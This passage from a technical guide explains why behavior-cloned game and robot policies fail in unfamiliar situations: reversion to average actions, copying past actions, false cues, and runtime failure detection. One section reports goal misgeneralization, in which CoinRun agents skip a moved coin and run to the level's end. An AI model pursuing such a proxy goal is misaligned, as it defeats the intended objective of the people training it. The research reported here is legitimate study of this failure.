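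Networks can also extrapolate without settling on a constant. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for inputs between $-3$ and $3$. Outside that range, a network built from ReLU units, which are linear for positive inputs and zero otherwise, continues roughly in a straight line, so it predicts about 27 at $x=6$ instead of 36. A network with smoother GELU units returned about 1,100 at $x=200$ instead of 40,000.

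Rocha and colleagues limit this claim to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalization layers, and they attribute the difference from Kang's results partly to the low-dimensional input. A policy that chooses among keys outputs probabilities, which are bounded, although it can still assign a high probability to the wrong key. A policy that outputs mouse movement as a raw number has no such bound. But unbounded output isn't enough to cause divergence, because Kang's image networks that predicted rewards with squared error also reverted to a constant. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value than one that is visibly diverging.

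### Evidence from policies

No one appears to have tested reversion directly on a cloned game policy, and Kang and colleagues name imitation learning as a subject for future work. The cave example is a prediction based on experiments with classifiers and regression networks, and the closest evidence from policies is mixed.

The closest experiment in a game used policies trained by reward. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained each policy on only four levels of *CoinRun*, a platform game that can generate unlimited levels, then compared the entropy of its action probabilities on those levels and on new ones. If policies revert to a broad mix of actions, entropy should be higher on the new levels, and it was, but only slightly. Entropy was higher on a random frame from a new level than on a random frame from a training level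 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. That figure is the median across the eight policies, which ranged from 52% to 76%. The new levels contained the same kinds of obstacles, so many of their frames may not have been very unfamiliar.

A robot policy trained by imitation instead returned to memorized movements. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, one for each cup position. The policy generates a whole sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Given unrelated pictures of a cat or a dog, it still produced a movement that closely matched one from training. With unfamiliar images in general, it kept returning to one or two of the memorized movements, whereas a policy that had reverted to the overall distribution would have drawn on all 30. The researchers attribute this to a large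 network memorizing a small dataset. Such a policy's failures would look fluent and purposeful, unlike the wandering in the cave.

Real action frequencies are also less tidy than the invented ones. In the *Minecraft* recordings that Baker and colleagues used, the most common choice was to press nothing, at 35% of all human actions. An early version of their cloned policy pressed nothing far more often, frequently more than 95% of the time, until they removed such frames from the training data. This was ordinary play, and reversion alone would have given only 35%, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a tendency to repeat the last action. Whatever the cause, idle data can matter a great deal. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) cut the motionless openings from a robot arm's demonstrations and saw success go from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

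### Choosing the fallback

If a network will fall back on a constant output, a developer can try to choose a loss that makes that output cautious. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with an image classifier that could also abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores an average of $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$, so the best constant choice is to abstain.

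Kang and colleagues compared two ways of training for this task on four datasets. One network predicted the reward of every option, and the program took the option with the highest prediction. As the images became less familiar, the predictions approached the averages above and the program abstained more often. The other network was an ordinary classifier trained to name the best option. Abstaining was never the best option for a training image, so the classifier's fallback didn't include abstaining, and the classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues don't present the reward predictor as the best available method for deciding when to abstain.

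This is hard to apply to a game. Action frequencies in the data determine a cloned policy's fallback, so making it cautious would mean adding a lot of waiting to the data, which could produce an agent that waits everywhere. Predicting rewards doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because walking forward is usually right in many games, whereas a blind guess in the classification task was usually wrong. Suppose stopping earns 0, and walking forward earned 1 in 95% of the recorded cases where a player chose it and lost 4 in the rest. Walking forward then averages 0.75, so it remains the fallback. The penalty would have to exceed 19 before stopping became the default.

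Relabeling only the unfamiliar examples may get around this for policies built on pre-trained models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. On questions beyond its knowledge, the model tended to give the kind of answer paired with unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. When the researchers changed those answers to "I don't know", the model increasingly said so on unfamiliar questions while still answering most familiar ones correctly. Using the same number of "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity did not work, because the model then gave that answer about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions. The equivalent in a game would be to find the recorded screens that the pre-trained model handles badly and label them with a cautious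 action, such as backing away, if that is safe there.

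## Policies that follow the wrong cue

An agent can also fail while its play looks smooth and purposeful. This happens when its policy has learned to act on a cue that merely accompanied the right action in the recordings, and the agent then reaches a place where that cue no longer indicates the right action.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same video, which shows the road and the dashboard, but for one network the dashboard is masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that sees it learns to brake when the light is on, which gives a low training loss because light and braking go together in the recordings. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, since the light only comes on after braking. The masked network had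 to learn about pedestrians, and it drives well. Researchers call this failure causal confusion: the policy mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause.

Cloning estimates $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$, which is close to 1 in the recordings. Safe driving depends on $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$, the chance that the expert would brake if someone switched the light on by hand. That chance is no higher than usual, because the light doesn't influence the driver.

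De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in three Atari games by drawing a symbol for the previous action on the screen. In *Pong*, the policy given the screen with the symbol had a lower loss on held-out recordings than one given the ordinary screen, but it earned less reward in play.

### Copying the last action

In games, the most common false cue is probably the player's own previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named reliance on this cue the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recorded driver waits at a red light and then accelerates when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action would be wrong at only one step of the recording, when the light changes, but a car driven by that policy would never start.

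Wen and colleagues expected policies to copy the previous action when consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from its input. Hiding the previous action from the network doesn't always prevent copying. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that policies commonly infer that action from earlier frames. For instance, if the view slides left between two frames, the player was turning right.

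Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. They applied it to the expert's runs and the clone's on six simulated robots. The clone's actions were more predictable on every robot, with errors roughly 3 to 38 times smaller, and the clones whose predictability most exceeded the expert's tended to get the lowest rewards. Some clones of HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, never started moving. Even so, policies with a history of two frames beat single-frame policies on five of the six robots, because one frame doesn't show speed.

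The best evidence from games comes from *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes an agent that ByteDance trained on more than 20,000 hours of play. The agent acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and over 90% of the recorded actions repeat the one before. When trained with the ordinary loss, the policy predicted 59% of recorded actions correctly, but only 12% on steps where the action changed. The team then halved a step's weight in the loss for each further repetition of the same action. Overall accuracy fell to 47%, while accuracy on changes rose to 39%. Despite its lower overall accuracy, the new policy played better, with success in live play rising from 14.5% to 22.2% on combat tasks and from 37.8% to 42.3% on menu tasks, and changing little elsewhere.

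### Why offline tests miss it

An offline test gives the policy the player's previous action at every step. One frame after the traffic light turns green, the recorded previous action is already "accelerate", so a policy that simply copies that action is right again. In live play, the policy receives its own previous action instead, and nothing corrects that action if it is wrong.

Held-out recordings don't expose the problem, because the false cue works just as well in them. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports that training and validation loss are both low, so the problem is not overfitting. De Haan and colleagues cite a *Grand Theft Auto V* driving experiment in which a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance the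 other policy did and had nearly twice as many collisions.

A policy that copies its earlier actions fails when the scene requires a different one, such as at the end of a corridor or when an enemy steps out. New regions may make this worse. If the signal from an unfamiliar screen fades, as it did in Kang's image networks, the signal from the action history does not, because a run of "forward" looks the same in a cave as on the surface. The policy might then copy its earlier actions in places where it would normally have responded to the screen. This is a conjecture, but it would explain an agent that plays well in familiar regions and walks steadily into walls elsewhere.

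A higher frame rate strengthens the temptation. Suppose a game has five actions and the player switches twice a second. A pure copycat knows only how often players switch, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other four actions:

| Decisions per second | Recorded actions that repeat the last one | Copycat's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1.23 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.46 |
| 60 | 97% | 0.19 |

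The player behaves identically in all three rows, but at 60 decisions per second, reading the screen can lower the average loss by at most 0.19, so the training signal for doing so is much weaker. Yue and colleagues also report that copying gets worse at higher frequencies. *TokenPB* (2026) describes the same problem in robot control, where a model can reach a low loss just by repeating its latest action and then stop improving.

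One crude remedy is to hide past actions from the policy. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, found that their policy had good offline metrics but played poorly until they did this. The remedy has a small drawback in *Need for Speed*, where players shift into gear at some point during the countdown to a race. Without its earlier actions as input, a policy can't learn that the shift becomes more likely as the countdown goes on. The successor model, Open-P2P, takes past actions as input again, because the team found that this made it hold keys down more like people do. A separate network for decoding actions and a larger dataset had already substantially reduced the copying of past actions.

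Not every policy that sees a history copies its past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a similar predictability test to robot policies. Policies trained by regression followed their past actions more closely than the experts did. But the actions of diffusion policies, which generate movements by removing noise, depended on earlier actions far less than the experts' did. Training these policies to predict past actions as well as future ones improved their performance. Long histories also contain other accidental patterns that a policy can pick up (*BPP*, 2026), so preventing copying doesn't guarantee that a policy uses its history well.

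### What more data and larger networks can fix

Yue and colleagues used Open-P2P to test whether scale reduces causal confusion, starting with a toy version of the braking problem. The network receives two binary features, whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on from the previous step, along with three features of random noise. It must decide whether to brake. The right policy considers only the obstacle, but obstacles last for several frames, so the light is usually a good predictor too. Their measure of causality is

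$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light}).$$

A policy that brakes 95% of the time for the obstacle alone and 5% of the time for the light alone has $c \approx 2.9$. Swapping the two percentages gives $-2.9$, and a perfect policy has $c=\infty$.

Every network with nonlinear layers came close to the causal solution, and deeper ones learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear policy can solve the task perfectly. The light is still off when an obstacle appears and still on just after it has gone, so the recordings contain enough information to separate the two cues. These frames are rare, but a network can lower its loss by getting them right.

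A commercial game has no such list of features, so the team measured how much Open-P2P's output depends on the picture. They took 32 recorded sequences, divided each into ten chunks, and replaced about half of the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game. The record of past actions stayed the same. With $o$ for the original frames, $\tilde o$ for the altered ones and $a$ for the past actions, the score of a policy $f$ is

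$$\text{score}(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{j=1}^{10} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(o_{i,j},a_{i,j})\,\|\,f(\tilde o_{i,j},a_{i,j})\big).$$

A policy that only copies the actions in its input scores zero. Across models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset. Even that dataset had 30 million frames, or about 400 hours of play, which is more than many projects have.

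A high score is only weak evidence of good play. The score kept rising after models had begun to overfit, and at some points in training, a model trained on 30 million frames outscored the same model trained on 500 million. Yue and colleagues therefore compared models at their lowest test loss and recommend considering the score and test loss together. The score also doesn't show whether a model attends to the right part of the picture. A driving policy that follows the dashboard light would score well, because swapping the frames also changes the light.

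The score is also of little use for predicting how a policy will act in a new region, because all the frames, including the swapped ones, come from recorded scenes. A policy that responds strongly to these frames could still revert to average actions in an unrecorded cave.

More data of the same kind also can't help if the false cue always works in that data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on *CoinRun* levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agents' skills carry over to the new levels but the intended goal doesn't. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem,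 and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Success rates can hide the problem, since agents also hit coins by accident. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected 59% of the moved coins, only slightly more than the 56% collected by a baseline agent. Another agent, which kept learning in the changed levels without any reward, went back for a coin it had missed. These agents all learned by reinforcement learning, but a cloned policy would face the same ambiguity, because running to the coin and running to the right look identical in recordings when the coin is always at the end.

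### A history that keeps the agent going straight

*MOON* (2026) examines how a policy's visual history affects its chances of recovering from a mistake. The experiments test navigation rather than games. An agent follows written directions through a simulated 3D environment, moving forward 25 centimeters or turning 15 degrees at a time. The researchers ran four existing policies on 600 routes each, without changing their weights. Whenever an agent strayed more than two meters from its route, they continued the run twice from the same position, once with the accumulated history and once with only the directions and the current frame.

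Clearing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% across 915 moments when a run had left the route. In runs that never left the route, clearing it cut the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%, so the history seems to be harmful only once a run has gone off course.

The harm came with a tendency not to turn, which the researchers call behavioral inertia. They looked at agents that had just left the route and stepped forward. A program that knew the shortest path to the goal continued without turning in only 2% of these cases. The policies did so in 48% of cases with their history and in 11% after it was cleared.

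One would expect the frames from the wrong corridor to be at fault. To test this, the researchers altered the history at 779 moments at least ten steps after the agent had strayed:

| History the policy receives | Success compared with no history |
|---|---|
| The full history | −13.2 points |
| The full history in shuffled order | −13.0 |
| A full-length history from another scene | −12.5 |
| Only the part up to leaving the route | −10.0 |
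| Copies of the current frame | −8.7 |
| Noise | −7.7 |
| The last two steps | −3.5 |

Removing the off-route frames recovered only about a quarter of the loss, and even a history of pure noise caused more than half of it. The researchers suspect that the presence and length of the history had themselves become cues. That would make sense if long histories in the training data usually came from experts who were on course and often right to carry on. The full history lowered StreamVLN's score by 16 points but NaVILA's by only 8, and NaVILA did about as well with a short history as with none.

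Clearing the history at the wrong moment can hurt performance, so the proposed remedy includes a test for when to clear it. The researchers froze the weights of a fifth policy and added two small sets of trained weights, amounting to less than 1% of its size. The first set uses the directions, the frames and the planned moves to estimate whether the agent is lost. If its score passes a threshold, the software clears the history once, and the second set, trained by reinforcement learning to recover from such positions, controls the agent until the end of the run.

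| Version | Success on the R2R-CE benchmark |
|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 63.8% |
| Clearing at random times | 58.2% |
| Clearing at the judge's alarm | 65.6% |
| Recovery weights at the alarm, without clearing | 67.4% |
| Clearing and recovery weights at the alarm | 69.0% |
| Clearing as soon as the agent strays, using the simulator's knowledge | 69.0% |

Forgetting alone gained 1.8 points, and most of the improvement came from the new weights. The difference between 67.4% and 69.0% wasn't statistically significant, although clearing also made the recovery training more effective. The last row suggests that an earlier and more reliable alarm would help a lot. The judge raised an alarm in 56% of the runs that the frozen policy would have failed, typically 13 steps after the agent strayed.

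The judge also raised an alarm in 13% of the runs that the frozen policy would have completed. The researchers had set the threshold to keep this rate at or below 10%, using a method that assumes new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. The test environments were new, which may be why the rate exceeded the limit. They also chose the 10% target because it gave the best results on the test routes, so the reported gain may be slightly too high.

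A similar remedy might help a game agent. Open-P2P's input covers 200 frames, or ten seconds, so an agent that has pushed against a wall for ten seconds has only that in its history. But the judge learned from routes where the simulator could label every position as on or off course, and an open-world game rarely has a single correct route. Without retraining, the system also raised success from 40.7% to 57.2% on a different task, searching for a named object, so the alarm isn't limited to tasks with written directions. In a long game, clearing the history would also erase anything useful in it, such as which door the agent has just found locked.

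## Finding out which failure you have

An agent that walks into a cave wall and keeps walking may have reverted to average actions, or it may be copying its own last action or receiving frames that the live program resized badly. New recordings of caves would not fix the resizing. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Much of the evidence for the later steps comes from robots and simulated driving, because few such tests on commercial games have been published.

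### Step 1: check the pipeline

The warning sign of a mismatch between recorded and live video is a policy that predicts held-out recordings well but plays badly everywhere, even in the regions it should know best. This pattern led Yue and colleagues to the mismatch in Open-P2P described earlier. The recordings had gone through lossy compression twice, once before the players uploaded them and again when the team shrank them to 192 × 192 pixels, but the live frames had not.

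To measure the effect, the team recorded a few videos without compression, made compressed copies with various settings, and compared the policy's action probabilities on both versions. The probabilities differed more with heavier compression, and less when the encoder stored colors as RGB rather than YUV, a format that separates brightness from color. NVIDIA's hardware encoders support only YUV, so the team settled for a mixture of light compression settings.

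The resizing mismatch arose because the training code used a function from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, while the live program used one written in Rust. The team made the two match and also altered the training images at random, with rotations of up to three degrees, color shifts, blur and noise. These alterations narrowed the gap further and improved live play.

Random alterations are probably a less dependable fix than matching the code. *SysNoise* (2023) measured how differences in decoding, resizing and color conversion affect image networks, and found that classification accuracy fell by up to 9.97%. Augmentation reduced these losses only a little. Even the same resizing algorithm can give different results in different software packages. If the training images were compressed, a developer can compress the live ones too. PyTorch's *OpenVLAImagePreprocessor*, a tool for robot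 policies, compresses each image as a JPEG and decodes it before resizing it.

A simple test for any game is to send one uncompressed clip through both the training code and the live code. If the action probabilities differ noticeably, the pipeline has a fault, whatever else may be wrong. The output side needs checking too, because too high a mouse sensitivity makes small corrections difficult. The program may also have loaded the wrong weights. In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, Jia (2026) had to guard against a loader that silently picked the latest saved version.

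### Step 2: start the agent in each region

Suppose a game has ten regions and an agent finishes 5% of its runs. It might get through nine regions every time and the other only 5% of the time, or it might get through each region about 74% of the time, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. Telling these cases apart with full runs takes many runs, because few of them reach the later regions. With savestates, which are stored snapshots of the game, a tester can start the agent at the entrance to each region and measure its success there.

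Yue and colleagues tested Open-P2P from three checkpoints each in *DOOM* and *Quake*, with three runs per checkpoint. Human judges counted wall collisions, missed targets and other mistakes. From the second *Quake* checkpoint, the largest model made 5.3, 8.5 and 2.0 mistakes per 100 seconds. Those runs varied more than the model's averages for the three *Quake* checkpoints, which ranged from 1.3 to 5.2, so three runs are too few to rank regions. Even with 30 runs, the standard error of a success rate can be as high as nine percentage points.

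The choice of snapshot also matters. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play *Pac-Man* on text versions of its mazes, partly by restarting games from saved states. In one training batch, the model won all 192 games. But of the 132 attempts that restarted in the hardest stage, 96 began with at most 15 of the original 118 pellets left, and 48 of those began with just one. The 132 attempts were also far from independent, because they used only eleven snapshots from three earlier games. In another run of the same project, success from normal starts peaked at 81%.

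It helps to save snapshots from both human runs and the agent's own. If the agent does well from the human snapshots and badly from its own, the problem is the state in which it arrives, perhaps with little health and no torches. If it fails from both, the problem is the region itself. However, loading a snapshot usually empties the policy's history. In the navigation experiments described earlier, clearing the history roughly doubled success after a mistake, so a tester should try each of the agent's own snapshots with and without the history that led up to it.

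Within a region, logging the stages of the task narrows the search further. Jia studied a robot policy with eight layers that had learned to copy a twelve-layer one. The small policy matched the large one on the standard offline checks, then failed all 72 live attempts at putting an eggplant in a basket, where the large one succeeded 40 times. In 24 of those trials with more detailed logs, the two policies got this far:

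| Stage | Large policy | Small policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the object | 20 | 18 |
| Grasped it | 20 | 11 |
| Kept hold of it | 19 | 11 |
| Brought it to the basket | 15 | 0 |

The small policy was somewhat worse at grasping but never managed the transport, which is where Jia then looked for the cause.

### Step 3: measure how far the region is from the data

The developer can first check how many minutes of recordings come from the region. A person can then play there for ten minutes, which gives 12,000 decisions at 20 per second. The developer can compute the policy's loss on those decisions. In the invented cave game, the loss would be about 3.0 instead of 0.5. If the loss is no higher than elsewhere and the agent still fails, compounding errors or copying are more likely than a lack of coverage. Copying can also produce a low loss, so it helps to separately score the moments when the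 player changes action.

How different the pictures look is a poor guide to the failure. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, agents had to find a named object, such as a bed, in simulated houses. Replacing that object with another of the same type shifted the image's colors by only about one gray level out of 255. Yet it cut the success rate of an agent trained from scratch with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, from 94% to 58%. New lighting shifted the colors five times as much but did not reduce the agent's success.

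Distances between the policy's own features are more relevant, because its actions depend on those features. Kang's discriminator score can use these features, and so can a method that *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applied to robots. One small network with fixed random weights turns the features into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to predict those numbers, using only data from successful runs under familiar conditions. Its predictions are less accurate on unfamiliar features, so the size of its error serves as the novelty score. In five robot tasks, this score was clearly higher on average in failed runs than in runs that succeeded despite altered objects or positions.

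But a low score doesn't rule out a shift, since changed rules can leave the pictures as they were.

### Step 4: change one thing at a time

A new region usually differs from the old ones in many ways at once. To test these differences separately, a developer can take a place where the agent plays well and change one thing at a time, whether the textures, the lighting, the camera's field of view, the layout or a rule such as gravity, while keeping the starting points the same. The developer can also start where the agent fails and remove one difference. If the agent can cross a dark cave only after the developer turns up the brightness, darkness was at least part of the problem.

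The most systematic example comes from outside games. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested policies that drive a simulated car, varying the scene, season, weather, time of day and type of other road users. They changed up to three of these at once and ran 100 episodes per condition, with the same routes and random seeds for every policy. Some of the average drops in success were:

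| Change from the training conditions | Drop in success |
|---|---|
| Countryside to city | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Countryside to city, and day to night | 29% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81% |

The effects are not additive. Moving to a city at night did slightly less harm than either change alone, possibly because street lighting restores some of the visible edges. The 81% figure needs some caution because it must come from policies trained on spring recordings. Spring gave the weakest policy in a separate comparison of training conditions, so a weak policy may explain part of the apparent interaction between season and darkness.

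The policy's visual features also strongly affected success. A transformer trained without pre-trained features fell from 100% success to 63%, 56% and 49% after one, two and three changes. With frozen features from BLIP-2, a large pre-trained model, it stayed between 87% and 90%. But each decision took over two seconds, which is far too slow for most games.

The experiment with simulated houses also tested changes one by one, for eight kinds of agent. New materials on the walls, floors and ceilings lowered average success from 94% to 66%, while new lighting, a new sky or added clutter left it at 89% or more. The same kind of change in materials reduced success from 96% to 87% in one house and from 90% to 32% in another, so one test location isn't enough. Combinations also need their own test, because the separate losses don't reliably predict the combined loss. For PPO, the separate losses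 added up to 94 points, but all the changes together lowered success by 64. For TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, the separate losses added up to 34 points, and the combination lowered success by 45.

Agents also differ in which changes hurt them, so you can't infer much about one agent from tests of another. In simulated robot tasks, Wibowo and colleagues found that the agent PIE-G coped fairly well with stronger changes of color and background but got much worse as the camera moved further. Two others, VRL3 and CURL, failed almost completely under the color and background changes but kept more of their performance when the camera moved.

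#### Changes the agent makes itself

In a long game, the agent's earlier actions change the scene too. The agent opens doors, leaves bodies on the floor and puts on new armor. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in robots. A robot that has learned to move an empty bowl into a cabinet may fail if it has just put a potato in the bowl, even though the potato doesn't get in the way.

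They took 44 simulated tasks, made one irrelevant change to each, and tested four imitation policies:

| Policy | Tasks with lower success | Average relative drop in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BC-RESNET-RNN | 68% | 67% |
| BC-RESNET-T | 66% | 35% |
| BC-VIT-T | 50% | 34% |
| OpenVLA | 66% | 54% |

These drops are averages over only the tasks that got worse, so they overstate the typical effect. Chance alone would lower the measured success on up to half of the tasks, so the 50% for BC-VIT-T is weak evidence of harm. Stronger evidence is that two or three changes lowered success on more tasks than one change did, and by a larger amount. Yang and colleagues also trained the policies on nearly 30 times as many demonstrations, covering 1,727 altered tasks. Success on the changed tasks rose from 25% to 31% for the first policy, fell by 10 and 13 points for two others, and stayed the same for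 OpenVLA.

For a game, this suggests testing the same room in its original state and as the agent leaves it. Timing may matter as well. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another robot benchmark, distinguishes changes made before a run starts from changes made partway through in response to what has happened. A game would need separate tests for a room that is dark from the start and a light that goes out during a fight.

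### Step 5: read the symptoms

By now it should be clear where the agent fails and which changes matter. Its behavior then helps to identify the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanders, with action probabilities close to the overall averages | The screen is unfamiliar and the policy has reverted | The probabilities move toward the averages as the novelty score rises | Recordings from the region, or a better visual encoder |
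| Repeats one action for many seconds | The policy is copying its past actions | Changing the past actions alters the output, but changing the picture hardly does | More weight on changes of action, hiding past actions, or clearing the history |
| Confidently does the wrong thing | A false cue, or changed rules | Moving only the suspected cue, or trying the same action from one savestate in the old and new versions | Recordings that separate the cue from the right action, or new data under the new rules |
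| Plays well until one event and never recovers | No recordings of recovery, a misleading history, or a rule that changed at that point | Starting just before and just after the event, with and without the history | Human corrections, clearing the history, or learning during play |

Reversion and copying can look identical on screen, but the probabilities usually tell them apart. In the invented game with five actions, a fully reverted policy gives "forward" a probability of 60%, with an entropy of 1.16 nats. A pure copycat at 20 decisions per second gives it 90%, with an entropy of 0.46 nats. And if the tester replaces the past actions with a series of left turns, the copycat starts turning left. (Yue's causality score makes the opposite change, replacing the pictures and keeping the actions.)

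The most visible symptom may not be the cause. When Jia's small policy failed to carry the eggplant to the basket, it commanded less upward movement than the large policy. Adding a constant correction didn't help. Forcing the upward command above a minimum preserved the grasp, but the robot still almost never finished the task. Further training on the original data left success at zero, as did extra recordings from the same kind of task.

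Replacing half of the training data with runs of the large policy in the test environment worked, with no other settings changed. The small policy then succeeded in 18 of 36 new trials, compared with 17 for the large one. This is a single case, but a comparison that changes only one part of the training is much better evidence of a cause than a plausible explanation of the symptom.

### Step 6: detect the shift during play

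If the agent is to change its behavior when it gets into trouble, the software needs an alarm. The obvious design computes a novelty score for every frame and raises the alarm above a threshold that only 1% of ordinary frames exceed. At 20 frames per second, this gives

$$20 \times 60 \times 0.01 = 12$$

false alarms per minute, or 720 per hour. If the frames were independent, the chance of a minute without any would be $0.99^{1200}$, or about six in a million. To keep the chance of a false alarm in an hour-long run down to 5%, the rate per frame would have to be about 0.00007%.

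One remedy is to require several alarms within a short window. Suppose the software acts only if at least 5 of the 20 frames in a second exceed the threshold. If frames were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 200 hours. But neighboring frames are nearly identical, so false alarms come in bursts. If each burst lasts one second, the same 1% of frames forms 36 bursts an hour, and each one triggers the software. Requiring half the frames in a ten-second window would filter out almost all of these bursts, but the software would react at least five seconds late.

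Römer and colleagues' system adds up the novelty score and the entropy of the policy's actions, each over a window of recent steps, and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. They set the thresholds using 10 to 50 successful runs per task and conformal prediction, a statistical method that can limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run instead of a single frame. Alarms based on single-step scores flagged most successful runs as failures.

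| Rule for the alarm | Failed runs caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% |
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals, strict threshold | 72% | 16% |

The statistical guarantee applies to the strict threshold but not to the sensitive one, and it covers only successful runs under conditions like those used for calibration. It doesn't cover a successful run through a new biome, which is a serious limitation in a long game. The researchers also chose the window lengths that gave the best test results, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

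Failures are hard to identify largely because unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. A novelty detector can flag every frame in a new region while the agent walks through it without trouble. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards the harmless ones. *Rewind-IL* (2026) applies to policies that predict overlapping sequences of actions. It checks whether successive predictions agree, rather than comparing frames with a fixed reference set.

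Detecting changed rules requires a different kind of detector, one that predicts what should happen next and compares it with what does. In *Monopoly*, such changes can be easy to spot. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) tested a detector on versions of the game that an independent team had secretly altered. The detector found 73.8% of the alterations with no false alarms. Some of those it missed didn't lower the agent's win rate, so they may not have mattered. Predicting the next frame of a 3D game is much harder, and a developer should measure both the delay before detection and the false alarms in the unchanged game, as *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) does.

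A progress check is cruder than a novelty score but often more useful. Once a minute, the software checks whether the agent has reached a new place, gained an item or advanced a quest. If 1% of checks raise a false alarm, that is about one every 100 minutes. The check also catches an agent stuck in a familiar corridor, where a novelty score would stay low. It reacts late, though, and needs a longer time limit for puzzles and boss fights. The developer can set that limit from how long human players went without progress there.

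## Widening the training data before the weights are fixed

If an agent fails in the caves because its recordings hardly show them, the simplest remedy is to train the policy on more of the situations it will face, then freeze its weights as before. A developer can seek out the missing situations or record so much play that few are missing. The second approach has produced more impressive results recently, but the first needs far fewer hours of play.

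### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the classical way of finding the missing situations. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy by behavior cloning.
2. Let that policy play, and store the screens it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right on each of those screens.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the total.
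5. Repeat from step 2 several times, and keep the policy that plays best.

In the caves, the first policy might get stuck at the first bend. The expert labels those screens "turn left". The second policy then gets around the bend but stops at a rockfall, and the expert labels those screens "attack". Each round produces data from wherever the agent currently fails.

In the earlier bound $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'$, $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate on the policy's own states, which are the states DAgger trains on. Let $e_i(\pi)$ be the error of policy $\pi$ on the states that the policy of round $i$, $\pi_i$, reached. Ross and colleagues drew on the theory of online learning, which shows that retraining on everything collected so far gives, after $N$ rounds,

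$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(\pi)+\gamma_N.$$

The left side is how badly each policy did on its own states, before it had trained on them. The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_N$, is the error of the best single policy on all those states together, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks toward zero as the rounds add up. At least one of the $N$ policies is no worse than their average, so its $\varepsilon'$ is at most $\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N$, and

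$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N).$$

As long as mistakes can be undone, the loss therefore grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. Suppose each mistake loses two seconds of play, or 40 decisions. A policy that errs in 1% of the states it reaches loses up to 24 minutes of an hour's play, and one that errs in 0.1% loses up to 2.4 minutes. Over ten hours, both figures are ten times as large.

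The guarantee relies on an online-learning result that assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Making the $\gamma_N$ term negligible also takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, or millions of rounds for an hour of play.

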